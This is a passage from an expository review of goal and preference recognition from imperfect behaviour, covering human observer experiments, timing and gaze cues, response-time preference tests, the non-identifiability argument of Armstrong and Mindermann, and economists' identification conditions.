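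A recogniser that plans can work in a new maze as soon as it has the map and the rules. GRAIL has to learn again if the goals change, and Elhadad and colleagues didn't test it on new layouts. Evidence from robotics suggests that this difference matters. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) write in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* that robots that copy demonstrations typically need hundreds or thousands of them and may still fail when the layout changes. Their own robot uses a planner to work out which task would make a demonstration sensible, then plans again for the new scene. It could learn transferable tasks from one to three demonstrations.

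Assumptions about a player's limits may not carry over to new players as easily as the rules of the game do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their recogniser, with its settings unchanged, on simulated players who examined about 8 positions at a time instead of 38. Given three quarters of the route, it ranked the true goal first 53% of the time, down from 73%. They attribute part of the fall to the players' more random behaviour, which would be hard to interpret even with the right settings. Accuracy rose to 90% when the players were better planners than the settings assumed.

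## How people judge goals from flawed play

People often work out what someone was trying to do from a failed attempt. Psychologists study this by showing observers clips of play and asking what the player wants. Observers allow for many kinds of mistakes and use evidence that most goal-recognition programs leave out, such as how long the player thinks and where the player looks.

### Seeing past a failed plan

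Alanqary and colleagues, whose simulated player can confuse goals, plan badly or slip, tested whether human observers allow for these mistakes. In one experiment, 18 people watched a player in the maze with three gems behind locked doors. In one clip, the player wasted a key on the first door to the red gem and got stuck at the next. As soon as the first door opened, observers concluded that the player was after the red gem, although they knew it was now out of reach. At the same moment, a softmax recogniser lowered its probability for red and raised it for yellow, the only gem the player could still reach without a key.

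In another experiment, 27 people watched players spell words with lettered blocks. One player built "cwoer". Observers recognised "cower" as soon as all five letters were in the tower, well before the player corrected the order. The softmax recogniser gave "cower" and "power" equal probabilities until the last block, because both words took the same number of actions to reach. For either word, the player had to take off three blocks, rebuild "ower" and add one more letter.

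The full model's answers correlated with the observers' at 0.88 for the maze and 0.89 for the blocks. Simpler models did as well on some clips. When the player in the maze took only a few false steps, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better. The softmax rule also matched observers well when a badly planned tower took only one or two actions to undo. The comparison somewhat favours the full model, which has more settings to adjust, because Alanqary and colleagues fitted each model's settings to each clip. They also designed the mistakes themselves, so observers may find real players harder to read.

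In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) asked people to explain their judgements. Thirty-six observers watched players of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. Some of these players took detours or got stuck. The researchers also analysed 132 predictions by commentators on professional matches of StarCraft, a real-time strategy game.

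Observers often justified their answer by a single telling move. One pointed out that the player had moved above a box, and so was probably about to push it down towards a particular square. When the moves suited none of the goals, observers tended to consider what would happen if the player carried on in the same way. These explanations are only indirect evidence, because people may not know how they reached a judgement. But an observer who looks for one telling move can ignore a walker's pointless loops, which wrongly raise a goal's probability under Ramírez and Geffner's formula.

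### Inefficient motion that people read quickly

Treger and Kaminka (2022), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, reanalysed an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush that used a robot arm instead of a game. Thirty people watched the arm reach for one of two objects along 14 different paths, from straight to very curved. They had to name the target as quickly as they could and were allowed only one guess.

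People answered fastest when the arm's path stayed furthest from the object it was not reaching for. That path was straight for one object, but for the other it was the least efficient path in the experiment. People were slow, and sometimes wrong, on some optimal paths. They were slowest when the arm started along a route that it also used, on other trials, to reach the other object.

Quick recognition of an inefficient path is compatible with inferring goals by comparing how efficient the path is for each object, because a curved path can be strong evidence for one object if it would be an even worse way to reach the other. However, the programs did not reproduce people's hesitation. Treger and Kaminka ran the methods of Ramírez and Geffner, Vered and Kaminka, and Masters and Sardina on a simulation of the 14 paths, and all three settled on the right object at identical points. Those points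 explained only 39% of the variation in people's response times. For one of the objects, the programs always decided early, while people's times varied from path to path. A fourth method, designed to measure how clearly a movement conveys its goal, explained 5% of the variation.

Treger and Kaminka suggest that people compare a movement with ones they have seen before, and assume it is efficient only when nothing similar comes to mind. Their program, which does this, explained 69% of the variation, and 80% when its library never included the observed path.

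This is a promising account, but the evidence comes from one task and from average response times. The observers had no library of curved paths at the start, so a direct test would compare their earliest answers with their later ones. They may also have waited until the arm was clearly moving away from one of the objects.

### What a pause suggests

Early in a game, a player's moves may fit several goals equally well, but the time the player takes over them can help distinguish those goals. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, give an example from Sokoban. The player can get a box to square A with a single push, while getting it to square B means pushing it away and then bringing it back. If the player stops to think before pushing, B becomes more likely, because a player who wanted A would not have needed to think.

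This reasoning applies Bayes' rule to thinking time. A later study, *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024), found that people solving such puzzles thought for an average of 2.84 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.75 seconds when it was hard. If thinking times follow exponential distributions with these averages, a pause of more than five seconds has a probability of 0.17 when the goal is easy and 0.52 when it is hard. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the hard goal after such a pause is 0.75. A move within one second has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.12, so the posterior probability of the easy goal is 0.71.

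In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether people's thinking times reveal their goals. Fifty people solved 24 puzzles in which the first move was forced, so only the time before it could reveal the goal. A program that used this time ranked the true goal 1.75 out of four on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The test had one case per puzzle, so it presumably averaged times over players, and a single player's pause would be less reliable.

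The same people then watched pairs of clips that were identical except that the player spent either half a second or three seconds on the last move. They chose the easy goal less often after the long pause, but they still preferred it to the hard one. The program switched to the hard goal because it assigned a very low probability to three seconds of thought about an easy push, while people apparently found it fairly normal.

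People may have been right to be cautious. A player may pause because of a distraction, and chess players tend to think longest when they are confused. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a player may plan a whole route before the first move and then play quickly, or make a familiar move by reflex. Some of their players seemed to work out the full solution at the start, while others planned only the next few steps.

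A poor model of thinking time can be worse than none. On ten standard recognition tasks with simulated times, where lower scores are better and guessing scores 10, the program scored 6.06 without timing, 3.76 with an accurate model of how long each move should take, and 7.48 with a cruder model. The accurate model had also generated the simulated times, so its improvement shows the most that timing could add.

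### Moves, pauses and impossible goals

People can also infer a goal that the player cannot reach. Zhang and colleagues begin the 2024 study with the example of a security guard who sees somebody stop for a long time outside a locked door. The pause suggests the person wanted to go in, because someone heading for the lounge would have walked past.

Their experiment compared moves, thinking time and whether a goal was possible. After trying 23 Sokoban puzzles, nine of them impossible, 95 people watched clips of another player and rated which of two squares the player was pushing a box towards. Some clips showed no moves at all, which revealed what observers expected beforehand. Others differed only in one key move or in the pause before it. The table gives observers' average confidence, from 0 to 1, that the player had the goal named in each row:

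| Goal and evidence | Before any moves | Evidence for this goal | Evidence for the other goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The possible goal, judged by the direction of a move | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| The easy goal, judged by a short or long pause | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The goal with one good route, judged by a short or long pause | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The direction of a move had by far the largest effect. Once observers had seen an informative move, whether the goal was possible made no measurable difference. A long pause lowered confidence in the easy goal by 0.11 compared with a short one, but confidence was still higher than before any moves. The researchers had meant the moves in these clips to be uninformative, but their simulations suggested that the moves carried some information about the goal.

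In the last row, the other goal had two good routes, so a long pause might mean that the player was choosing between them. Observers almost ignored this clue, and they were right to give it little weight. When people solved these puzzles themselves, they took 6.83 seconds with two good routes and 5.94 with one, so the pause was weak evidence. Observers' judgments on these maps still depended on whether the two-route goal was possible.

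Before seeing any moves, observers chose the possible goal over the impossible one 61% of the time. This seems to be part of a more general preference for easy goals, because on maps with one easy goal it made no significant difference whether the harder one was possible. Zhang and colleagues captured the preference with a simple prior. Each goal's difficulty is 5 plus the number of steps in the shortest solution, with impossible goals counted as 26 steps, and

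P(A) = difficulty of B / (difficulty of A + difficulty of B).

If A takes 5 steps and B takes 15, their difficulties are 10 and 20, so A's starting probability is 0.67. If B is impossible, A's starting probability rises to 0.76. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with observers' expectations.

Zhang and colleagues modelled the final judgements by combining different priors with different ways of calculating the likelihood. With this prior, a model that used both moves and timing matched observers about as well as one without timing, and perhaps slightly worse. Timing improved the match only on the maps with one easy goal. Observers did respond to pauses on those maps, so the lack of overall improvement may reflect a poor model of timing as much as a weak effect.

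How well a model matched observers' judgments depended more on the planner than on the prior or the timing. Models that simulated a player who looks a few steps ahead matched them much better than Ramírez and Geffner's method, which compares complete optimal plans. Observers apparently expected the player to plan along the way, as most of them had done when solving the puzzles.

### Watching the player's eyes

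Gaze can reveal a plan before the player makes any move towards it. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition*, recorded eye movements during 20 games of Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim train routes to connect secret pairs of cities. An opponent who guesses the cities can block the routes between them.

Their program scores each route by how often and how long the player has looked at it, and uses the scores as a prior:

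P(intention | moves, gaze) ∝ P(moves | intention) × P(intention | gaze).

The program calculates the likelihood of the moves by comparing plans, as other cost-based recognisers do. It listed the ten routes, out of 79, that it rated the player most likely to claim. Its precision (the share of listed routes that were correct) was 71% with gaze and 47% without. With gaze, it also made correct predictions earlier, on average 327 seconds before the player claimed the route, compared with 233 seconds without.

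Using gaze did not improve precision in three of the games and reduced it in one, where the players kept trying to block each other and changed their plans quickly. Their earlier glances then pointed to plans they had already abandoned.

People can also use gaze to infer a player's intentions. In *Evaluating Real-Time Gaze Representations to Infer Intentions in Competitive Turn-Based Strategy Games* (Newn, Velloso and colleagues, 2017), spectators saw a player's gaze in nine visual formats and inferred the player's intentions accurately with all of them. In *Looks can be deceiving* (Newn, Allison and colleagues, 2018), players understood an opponent's plans better when they saw a live display of the opponent's gaze.

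Eye movements may also help distinguish an oversight from a deliberate choice, as they did for a few apparent lapses in four-in-a-row. A chess player who never looks at the piece attacking their queen probably lost the queen by accident, whereas a parent who is losing on purpose has probably looked at the attacking piece. The evidence is weaker when the player did look, because people can look at a threat without understanding it.

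### Recovering a preference from noisy choices

In Sokoban, a recogniser needs a model of how long it should take to plan for each goal. Economists have found a simpler case in which it needs much less information. A person repeatedly chooses between two options, x and y, and does not always choose the same one. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) asked when an observer can tell which option the person prefers.

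Let v be the value of x minus the value of y, as it seems to the person when choosing. It varies between occasions, and the person picks x whenever v is positive. Preferring x means v is positive on average.

As with quantal response, an observer can't infer the preference from choices without assuming something about how v varies. Suppose v is about +1 60% of the time and about −2 the other 40%. The person usually picks x, but the average of v is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so they prefer y.

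Such lopsided noise can arise naturally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person whose attitude to risk varies and who must choose between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. This person takes the certain payment 60% of the time but values the gamble slightly more on average, because they sometimes like it very much and never dislike it as strongly.

Response times can resolve the problem if people choose faster when v is further from zero. In the example with +1 and −2, the person would choose y quickly and x slowly, which warns the observer that the less common choice reflects a stronger feeling. Let p be the probability of choosing x, and let F(t | x) be the share of x choices that take no longer than t. The person must prefer x to y, or at least like it equally, if

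p × F(t | x) ≥ (1 − p) × F(t | y) for every time t.

In other words, if the observer counts only the choices made within some time limit, x must be at least as common as y, whatever the limit. Suppose two people each make 100 choices:

| Time limit | Ann: x | Ann: y | Ben: x | Ben: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 seconds | 50 | 30 | 45 | 38 |
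| No limit | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If this pattern holds at every limit in between, Ann prefers x. Ben chose x equally often, but most of his fastest choices were for y. His choices fail the test, so the observer can't conclude that he prefers either option.

The proof starts from the fact that choices made within a given time are those where v was further from zero than some cut-off k. The condition therefore means that v is above k at least as often as it is below −k, for every k. The average of v equals the sum, over all cut-offs k, of the probability that v is above k minus the probability that it is below −k, so it can't be negative. The observer only needs to know that response time falls as v gets further from zero, and in the same way for both options, not how quickly it falls.

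The test also doesn't lose much by being cautious. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, given enough data, it always identifies the preferred option if the noise is symmetric, as the softmax rule implies. In that case, the observer gets the same answer as somebody who assumed the softmax rule, without the risk of being misled if that rule is wrong.

### When response times mislead

The theorem depends on the link between strong preferences and fast choices. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) cite many laboratory experiments that support this link, and some evidence from outside the laboratory, including how long eBay sellers take to answer offers. They also used response times to correct for the effects of two ways of presenting a choice, each of which pushed people towards a different option. Their estimate of people's real preferences closely matched what people chose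 under a neutral presentation, but it relied on the assumption that both presentations influenced an undecided person equally strongly.

The link between fast choices and strong preferences can fail when some choices are simpler than others. Benkert and colleagues give the example of choosing between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. People quickly choose the extra dollar because the comparison is easy, although they hardly care about a dollar. A chess player may likewise recapture a piece at once because the move is obvious, but think for a long time about a choice that matters far more.

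Tiredness is fairly harmless if it slows every choice by the same proportion. Benkert and colleagues suggest correcting for a person's general speed by timing their answer to a baseline question, though this can't correct for confusion about a particular choice. Tiredness is a bigger problem if the player stops calculating and plays the first move that comes to mind, because these moves are fast and may be counted as strong preferences in the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses complicate the usual pattern in which errors are slower than correct answers.

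Distractions add delays unrelated to the choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the test would detect a preference without these delays, it will still detect it with them. But the delays can also make the test pass when it shouldn't, because heavy distraction leaves the observer with little more than the choice frequencies. In the example with +1 and −2, suppose distractions vary so much that choices of x and y take equally long. Then x is more common within every time limit, and the test wrongly concludes that the person prefers x.

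Even an alert player rarely provides enough data in a board game, because the test requires the same choice many times and few chess positions recur. An observer could combine many players' choices in a common position, but that would reveal their average preference, not any one player's. A player who looks only a few moves ahead may also mistakenly choose a losing move, quickly and repeatedly. Their response times will show that they prefer the move, but not that they expected it to win.

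A player who has already decided can bluff by pretending to hesitate. The theorem can't detect this, because it assumes that decision time depends on how strongly the player favours an option. Players can also mislead observers with their gaze. Newn and colleagues note in their 2018 study that players who sit together control where they look to avoid giving away their plans. The players that Singh and colleagues observed knew that their eyes were being tracked, but had little reason to mislead anyone because they believed that their opponents couldn't see the results.

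If a player may be bluffing, a recogniser should trust a long pause less than a quick move. Anyone can wait before playing an obvious move, but it is harder to play a difficult move both quickly and well, unless the player worked it out during the opponent's turn.

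## Whether behaviour alone can separate a goal from a mistake

Every method of inferring goals from flawed play assumes something about how players go wrong. Even treating a long pause as a sign of a difficult goal assumes that difficult goals take longer to plan for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such assumptions, no amount of behaviour can reveal both what a player wants and how they err, even to an observer who prefers simple explanations.

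### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a goal, written as a reward function R, combined with a planner p. Together they produce π, the person's behaviour in every situation:

p(R) = π.

The planner p includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The observer sees the policy π and has to work out both p and the reward R.

For any behaviour and any goal, some planner links the two. The proof is very short: take a planner that ignores its goal and always produces that behaviour. A chess position with one sound move and one losing move shows what follows. If the only possible goals are winning and losing, there are four possible planners:

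| Planner | Move if the goal is to win | Move if the goal is to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Sound | Losing |
| Perverse | Losing | Sound |
| Always plays the sound move | Sound | Sound |
| Always plays the losing move | Losing | Losing |

Suppose the player makes the losing move. Two planners produce this move if the goal is to win, and two if the goal is to lose. An observer who initially considered all planners equally likely and both goals equally likely still gives each goal a probability of one half. Watching more positions doesn't help. With ten such positions there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and for either goal, exactly one planner in 1,024 produces the observed behaviour.

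An assistant acting for this player would have no safe choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the assistant does, it falls short on some goal by at least half the largest possible amount.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something.

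Consider a chess player who keeps losing. A sensible observer might think of a weak player who wants to win, or a skilled one who wants to lose. But there are also degenerate explanations, which fit the behaviour perfectly without saying anything useful about it:

- The player has no goal and simply plays these moves.
- The player's goal is to play exactly these moves. Each earns a point, and the player always takes the action that earns most at once.
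- Each of these moves costs the player a point, and the player always takes the action that earns least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these explanations are about as simple as any can be:

1. Running any planner on its goal produces the behaviour. The shortest program for the behaviour is therefore hardly longer than the shortest program for a planner and goal that fit it.
2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behaviour into any of the degenerate explanations.
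3. Each degenerate explanation is therefore nearly as short as the simplest explanation that fits.
4. Sensible explanations are longer, so a preference for simplicity will favour the degenerate ones.

Simplicity also can't be used to choose between an explanation and its opposite. Suppose a weak player wants to win but makes mistakes. The opposite explanation is that the player wants to lose and makes the same moves because of mistakes in trying to lose. A skilled player who wanted to lose would refuse a free checkmate, but this player takes it by mistake whenever the weak player would. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first because it changes only two signs, one in the goal and one in the planner.

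The softmax rule has the same symmetry, because it depends only on β times value. A player who values a win at 1 and a loss at −1, and has a β of 2, plays exactly like one who values a win at −1 and a loss at 1, and has a β of −2. Recognisers normally allow only positive values of β, which rules out the second player before the first move.

### Weak points in the simplicity argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could express the sensible explanation as a single 0 and require millions of symbols for every alternative. Their proof assumes a language in which steps such as changing a sign or picking the largest number are short. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

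An explanation that is "nearly as simple" as another can also be far less probable. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. The third step therefore doesn't show that the observer would choose a degenerate explanation. If the sensible explanation were the shortest way to generate the behaviour, the degenerate ones would probably be slightly longer, and the observer would choose correctly.

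The argument then depends on the fourth step, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture and support with three reasons. First, a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate goals from errors.

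These reasons show that sensible explanations are complex, but the conjecture holds only if they are more complex than the behaviour requires. The behaviour is itself complex, since a human brain produced it. The laws of physics are also complicated, and still incomplete after centuries of work, yet few people conclude that physicists should stop preferring simple theories.

Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is about what the explanations imply about mistakes. Under each degenerate explanation, the player falls short by the same amount at every step, and in two cases that amount is zero. A sensible explanation implies a different shortfall in each position, so it needs extra information. This would add little to the explanation's length if the shortfalls could be calculated from the behaviour in a simple way, but nobody has found one. The argument therefore makes the conjecture plausible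 but doesn't prove it.

The problem of the opposite goal remains even if the conjecture is false. Changing the sign might make the description a few bits longer in one language and a few bits shorter in another, so simplicity alone gives little reason to believe that a player wants to win rather than lose.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, a player with no goal is still one of the simplest explanations. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate explanations, but it still allows an explanation that uses one of them for half of the positions and another for the rest.

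### What the rules of a game exclude

A recogniser for a board game usually has a short list of goals, such as winning, drawing and losing. This list rules out a player with no goal and a player whose goal is to play exactly the observed moves. It still allows a player who wants to win but whose planner doesn't use that goal, and a reversed player who wants to lose but plans against that goal. The recogniser must therefore also restrict which planners it considers.

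To separate a goal from a mistake, the recogniser may only need to assume that players choose moves that serve their goal more often than moves that don't. In the formula that Anderson and colleagues fitted to chess endgames, amateurs are 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If half the legal moves are blunders, an amateur who wants to win plays a sound move 94% of the time, while an equally skilled player who wants to lose does so 6% of the time. Three sound moves in such positions give odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of wanting to win, even if the player goes on to lose the game.

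Systematic errors break that assumption in particular positions. A player with short look-ahead almost always falls into a distant trap, just as if they wanted to lose. Suppose the recogniser allows two planners, one that looks far ahead and one that doesn't, and sees the player in two kinds of position:

| Player | Checkmate available in one move | Tempting move that loses much later |
|---|---|---|
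| Wants to win, long look-ahead | Gives checkmate | Avoids it |
| Wants to win, short look-ahead | Gives checkmate | Plays it |
| Wants to lose, long look-ahead | Declines | Plays it |
| Wants to lose, short look-ahead | Declines | Avoids it, because it looks strong |

All four patterns differ, so the two positions together identify both the goal and the look-ahead. If the recogniser also allows a reversed version of each planner, every pattern fits both goals again.

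### Perfect knowledge and short records

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise, so collecting more games can't solve the problem they describe. A real recogniser faces a separate difficulty, because it may have only forty moves from one game. If those moves include several traps but no easy checkmate, a weak player who wants to win and a skilled one who wants to lose look the same even with the four planners in the table. More games will probably distinguish them, provided the list of planners is right.

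An observer could also look at how the player reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but the calculations use different information.

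Anyone who could read Alice's calculation could tell which goal she had, if they knew what each quantity in it stood for. Gaze and response times offer a partial view of the calculation. But they are also behaviour, so someone could invent a planner that explains them under either goal.

### How much rationality to assume

People agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this agreement by assumptions that people share and did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable.

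Philosophers had already made a similar point about interpreting people. Donald Davidson argued that nobody can work out what a speaker means and believes without assuming that most of their beliefs are true and fit together. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

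An interpreter who assumes full rationality has to treat every blunder as a deliberate choice, so later philosophers asked how much rationality is necessary. Christopher Cherniak argued that an agent must draw some of the conclusions that follow from its beliefs, but need not draw them all. Richard Grandy proposed that interpreters should assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected in much the same way as their own. For a chess recogniser, Cherniak's condition resembles requiring β to be positive, while Grandy's resembles using a model of the mistakes people usually make. With such a model, the recogniser can identify a habitual mistake that it would take for a preference if it only required β to be positive, but it needs to know a good deal about people.

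The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* notes that observers take Dennett's intentional stance to predict behaviour, whereas helping a person requires knowing their actual goals. Good predictions don't guarantee a sensible division into goal and error. According to the essay, that someone has certain preferences is an interpretation rather than a fact about the world, and people find it natural because evolution gave them the same capacity for empathy. An observer who could predict human behaviour perfectly could conclude that people are fully rational, and "would not be wrong".

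A reader quoted in the essay objects that simplicity might still favour one explanation once the observer considers the physical person, because somebody who competently pursues good outcomes may be easier to explain physically than somebody who pursues bad outcomes and systematically fails. This is persuasive for games. Ratings rose when people practised four-in-a-row, so if they were trying to lose, they got steadily worse at it. Practice normally brings people closer to what they are trying to do, but that is a general belief about how people learn, and the record of moves doesn't establish it.

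### Learning a planner from known goals

A recogniser that observes a player pursuing known goals can try to learn the player's whole planner, not just β. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated players in small mazes, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some players were optimal, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or wrong about how likely they were to slip. Each type also had a noisy version.

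A neural network modelled the planner, predicting the player's moves from a maze and its rewards. Once the network had learned a player's habits, the program could infer the rewards in a new maze by adjusting them until the predicted moves matched the real ones.

The method assumes that a player plans in the same way in similar mazes. Shah and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because a player who plans optimally for one goal behaves the same as one who plans as badly as possible for the opposite goal. They therefore tried two additional assumptions. In one version, the program was given the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. In the other, it was given none, but its network started as a nearly optimal planner and then adjusted to the player.

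The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, averaged over all types of player:

| Assumption about the player | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 67.0% |
| Follows the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| Same planner everywhere, and known rewards in most mazes | 89.5% |
| Same planner everywhere, and close to optimal | 86.4% |
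| Same planner everywhere, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The version in the last row learned almost nothing about the players' goals, although its training mildly favoured simple networks. Yet it predicted moves better than the others. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal player's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. A recogniser can therefore predict moves well without having found the goal.

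Learning the planner introduced error, because the network could only approximate one. For the optimal player, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. But the same calculation recovered only 8.7% for a player who followed the softmax rule. Shah and colleagues conclude that recognisers need a compromise between learning from data and using existing knowledge of human biases. They also warn that people's biases may differ between tasks, whereas all of the learned versions assume that they stay the same.

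Schwarzer and colleagues use a network that infers rewards without modelling the planner. They prove that with unlimited examples, its answers become as accurate as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples and that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer.

With labelled examples, even misleading behaviour can reveal a goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached for a point offset from its target, in the extreme case on the opposite side of the workspace. This behaviour suggests the wrong goal, but a network trained on labelled examples could learn the offset and recover the target. In another test, the task was to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the arm only gestured towards the destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared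 with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Learning to infer the rewards took 1,280 example tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards.

Horter and colleagues rely on an outside judge instead of examples with known goals. When people compare answers from a language model, a second language model estimates how likely each preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the method lowers β when that likelihood is high. The tests used questions with known right answers, such as probability puzzles. For matters of taste, the judge would have to distinguish biases from real preferences, which is the original problem.

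Someone must also supply the known goals. An experimenter who tells people to win and pays them for winning still has to assume that they adopt that goal. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour that needs interpreting. For example, a parent who has just lost to a child on purpose may claim to have tried hard.

### The conditions economists use

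Economists infer preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to replace a car. Rawat and Rust (2026) review the methods in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists usually assume that people choose optimally but have reasons the observer can't see. As with quantal response, one distribution of these reasons gives the softmax rule. Under this assumption, however, the variation that a goal recogniser would treat as noise is not error.

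Even with this assumption, an observer can't determine what people want from their behaviour alone. Suppose a player chooses among three moves with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An observer can set the reward for each move to the natural logarithm of its probability, which gives −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Applying the softmax rule to these rewards, with β at 1, gives back the original probabilities. The rewards describe a goal of doing exactly what the player did, and they fit perfectly even when the observer knows the planner. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the same method works for whole sequences of decisions.

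Part of the difficulty is that a player's behaviour supplies fewer independent numbers than there are rewards to infer. A game with ten positions and four moves in each has 40 rewards, but the four move probabilities in each position must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem, credited to Magnac and Thesmar among others, on what remains unknown. Adding rewards that cancel out at the player's discount rate, like those for entering and leaving a room in the earlier example, doesn't change a softmax player's choices, so no amount of data can show whether the original rewards included them.

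Rawat and Rust explain that these equivalent sets of rewards can predict different behaviour once actions have different consequences, for instance after a change in the rules. To pick out one set, economists usually add several conditions:

- The private reasons follow a known probability distribution.
- People correctly judge how likely each consequence of an action is, which economists call rational expectations.
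- The economist knows how much people discount future rewards.
- The rewards follow a formula with few adjustable numbers, or one action in every situation has a known reward.

A study of people reading serial fiction used the last condition. Readers can always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at zero, which let them calculate the rewards for reading on. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while giving wrong rewards and wrong predictions about new situations.

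Rational expectations is a poor assumption for chess because it rules out many of the mistakes a recogniser needs to detect, such as falling into a trap. Rawat and Rust also mention a tennis study in which Anderson, Rosen and colleagues assumed the goal instead. They reasonably assumed that servers wanted to win the game. This assumption, together with some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, let them infer what the servers wrongly believed about their serves.

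### Changing the situation to test the player

Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can identify a person's rewards, up to an added constant, by watching that person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. In a game, an opponent can create such differences by changing strategy.

In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a player who responds to an opponent's known strategy according to the softmax rule. They prove that in some games, if the opponent never changes strategy, even unlimited observations can't guarantee a better than even chance of finding a nearly best strategy against that player.

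Suppose the opponent goes left half the time and right half the time. The player has a safe move worth 5 points and a risky move worth 10 points if the opponent goes in the direction the player prefers and nothing otherwise. The observer doesn't know which direction that is. Both moves are worth 5 points on average for either preference, so the observer can't learn the preference from the player's choices. If the opponent starts going left 90% of the time, the risky move is worth 9 points to a player who prefers left and 1 point to a player who prefers right. With β at 0.5, the player who prefers left chooses the risky move 88% of the time, and the player who prefers right chooses it 12% of the time.

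Bergerault and colleagues' program chooses strategies that will reveal the most about the player. The loss from its remaining uncertainty roughly halves each time the number of observations quadruples. The method still assumes that the player follows the softmax rule and that the player's rewards depend on features given to the program in advance.

A chess player can test whether an opponent is trying to win by leaving a queen undefended or allowing checkmate in one move. A weak player who wants to win will usually take the queen or give checkmate, while a skilled player who wants to lose will look for a reason not to. But a skilled player who suspects a test can take the queen and lose the game later.
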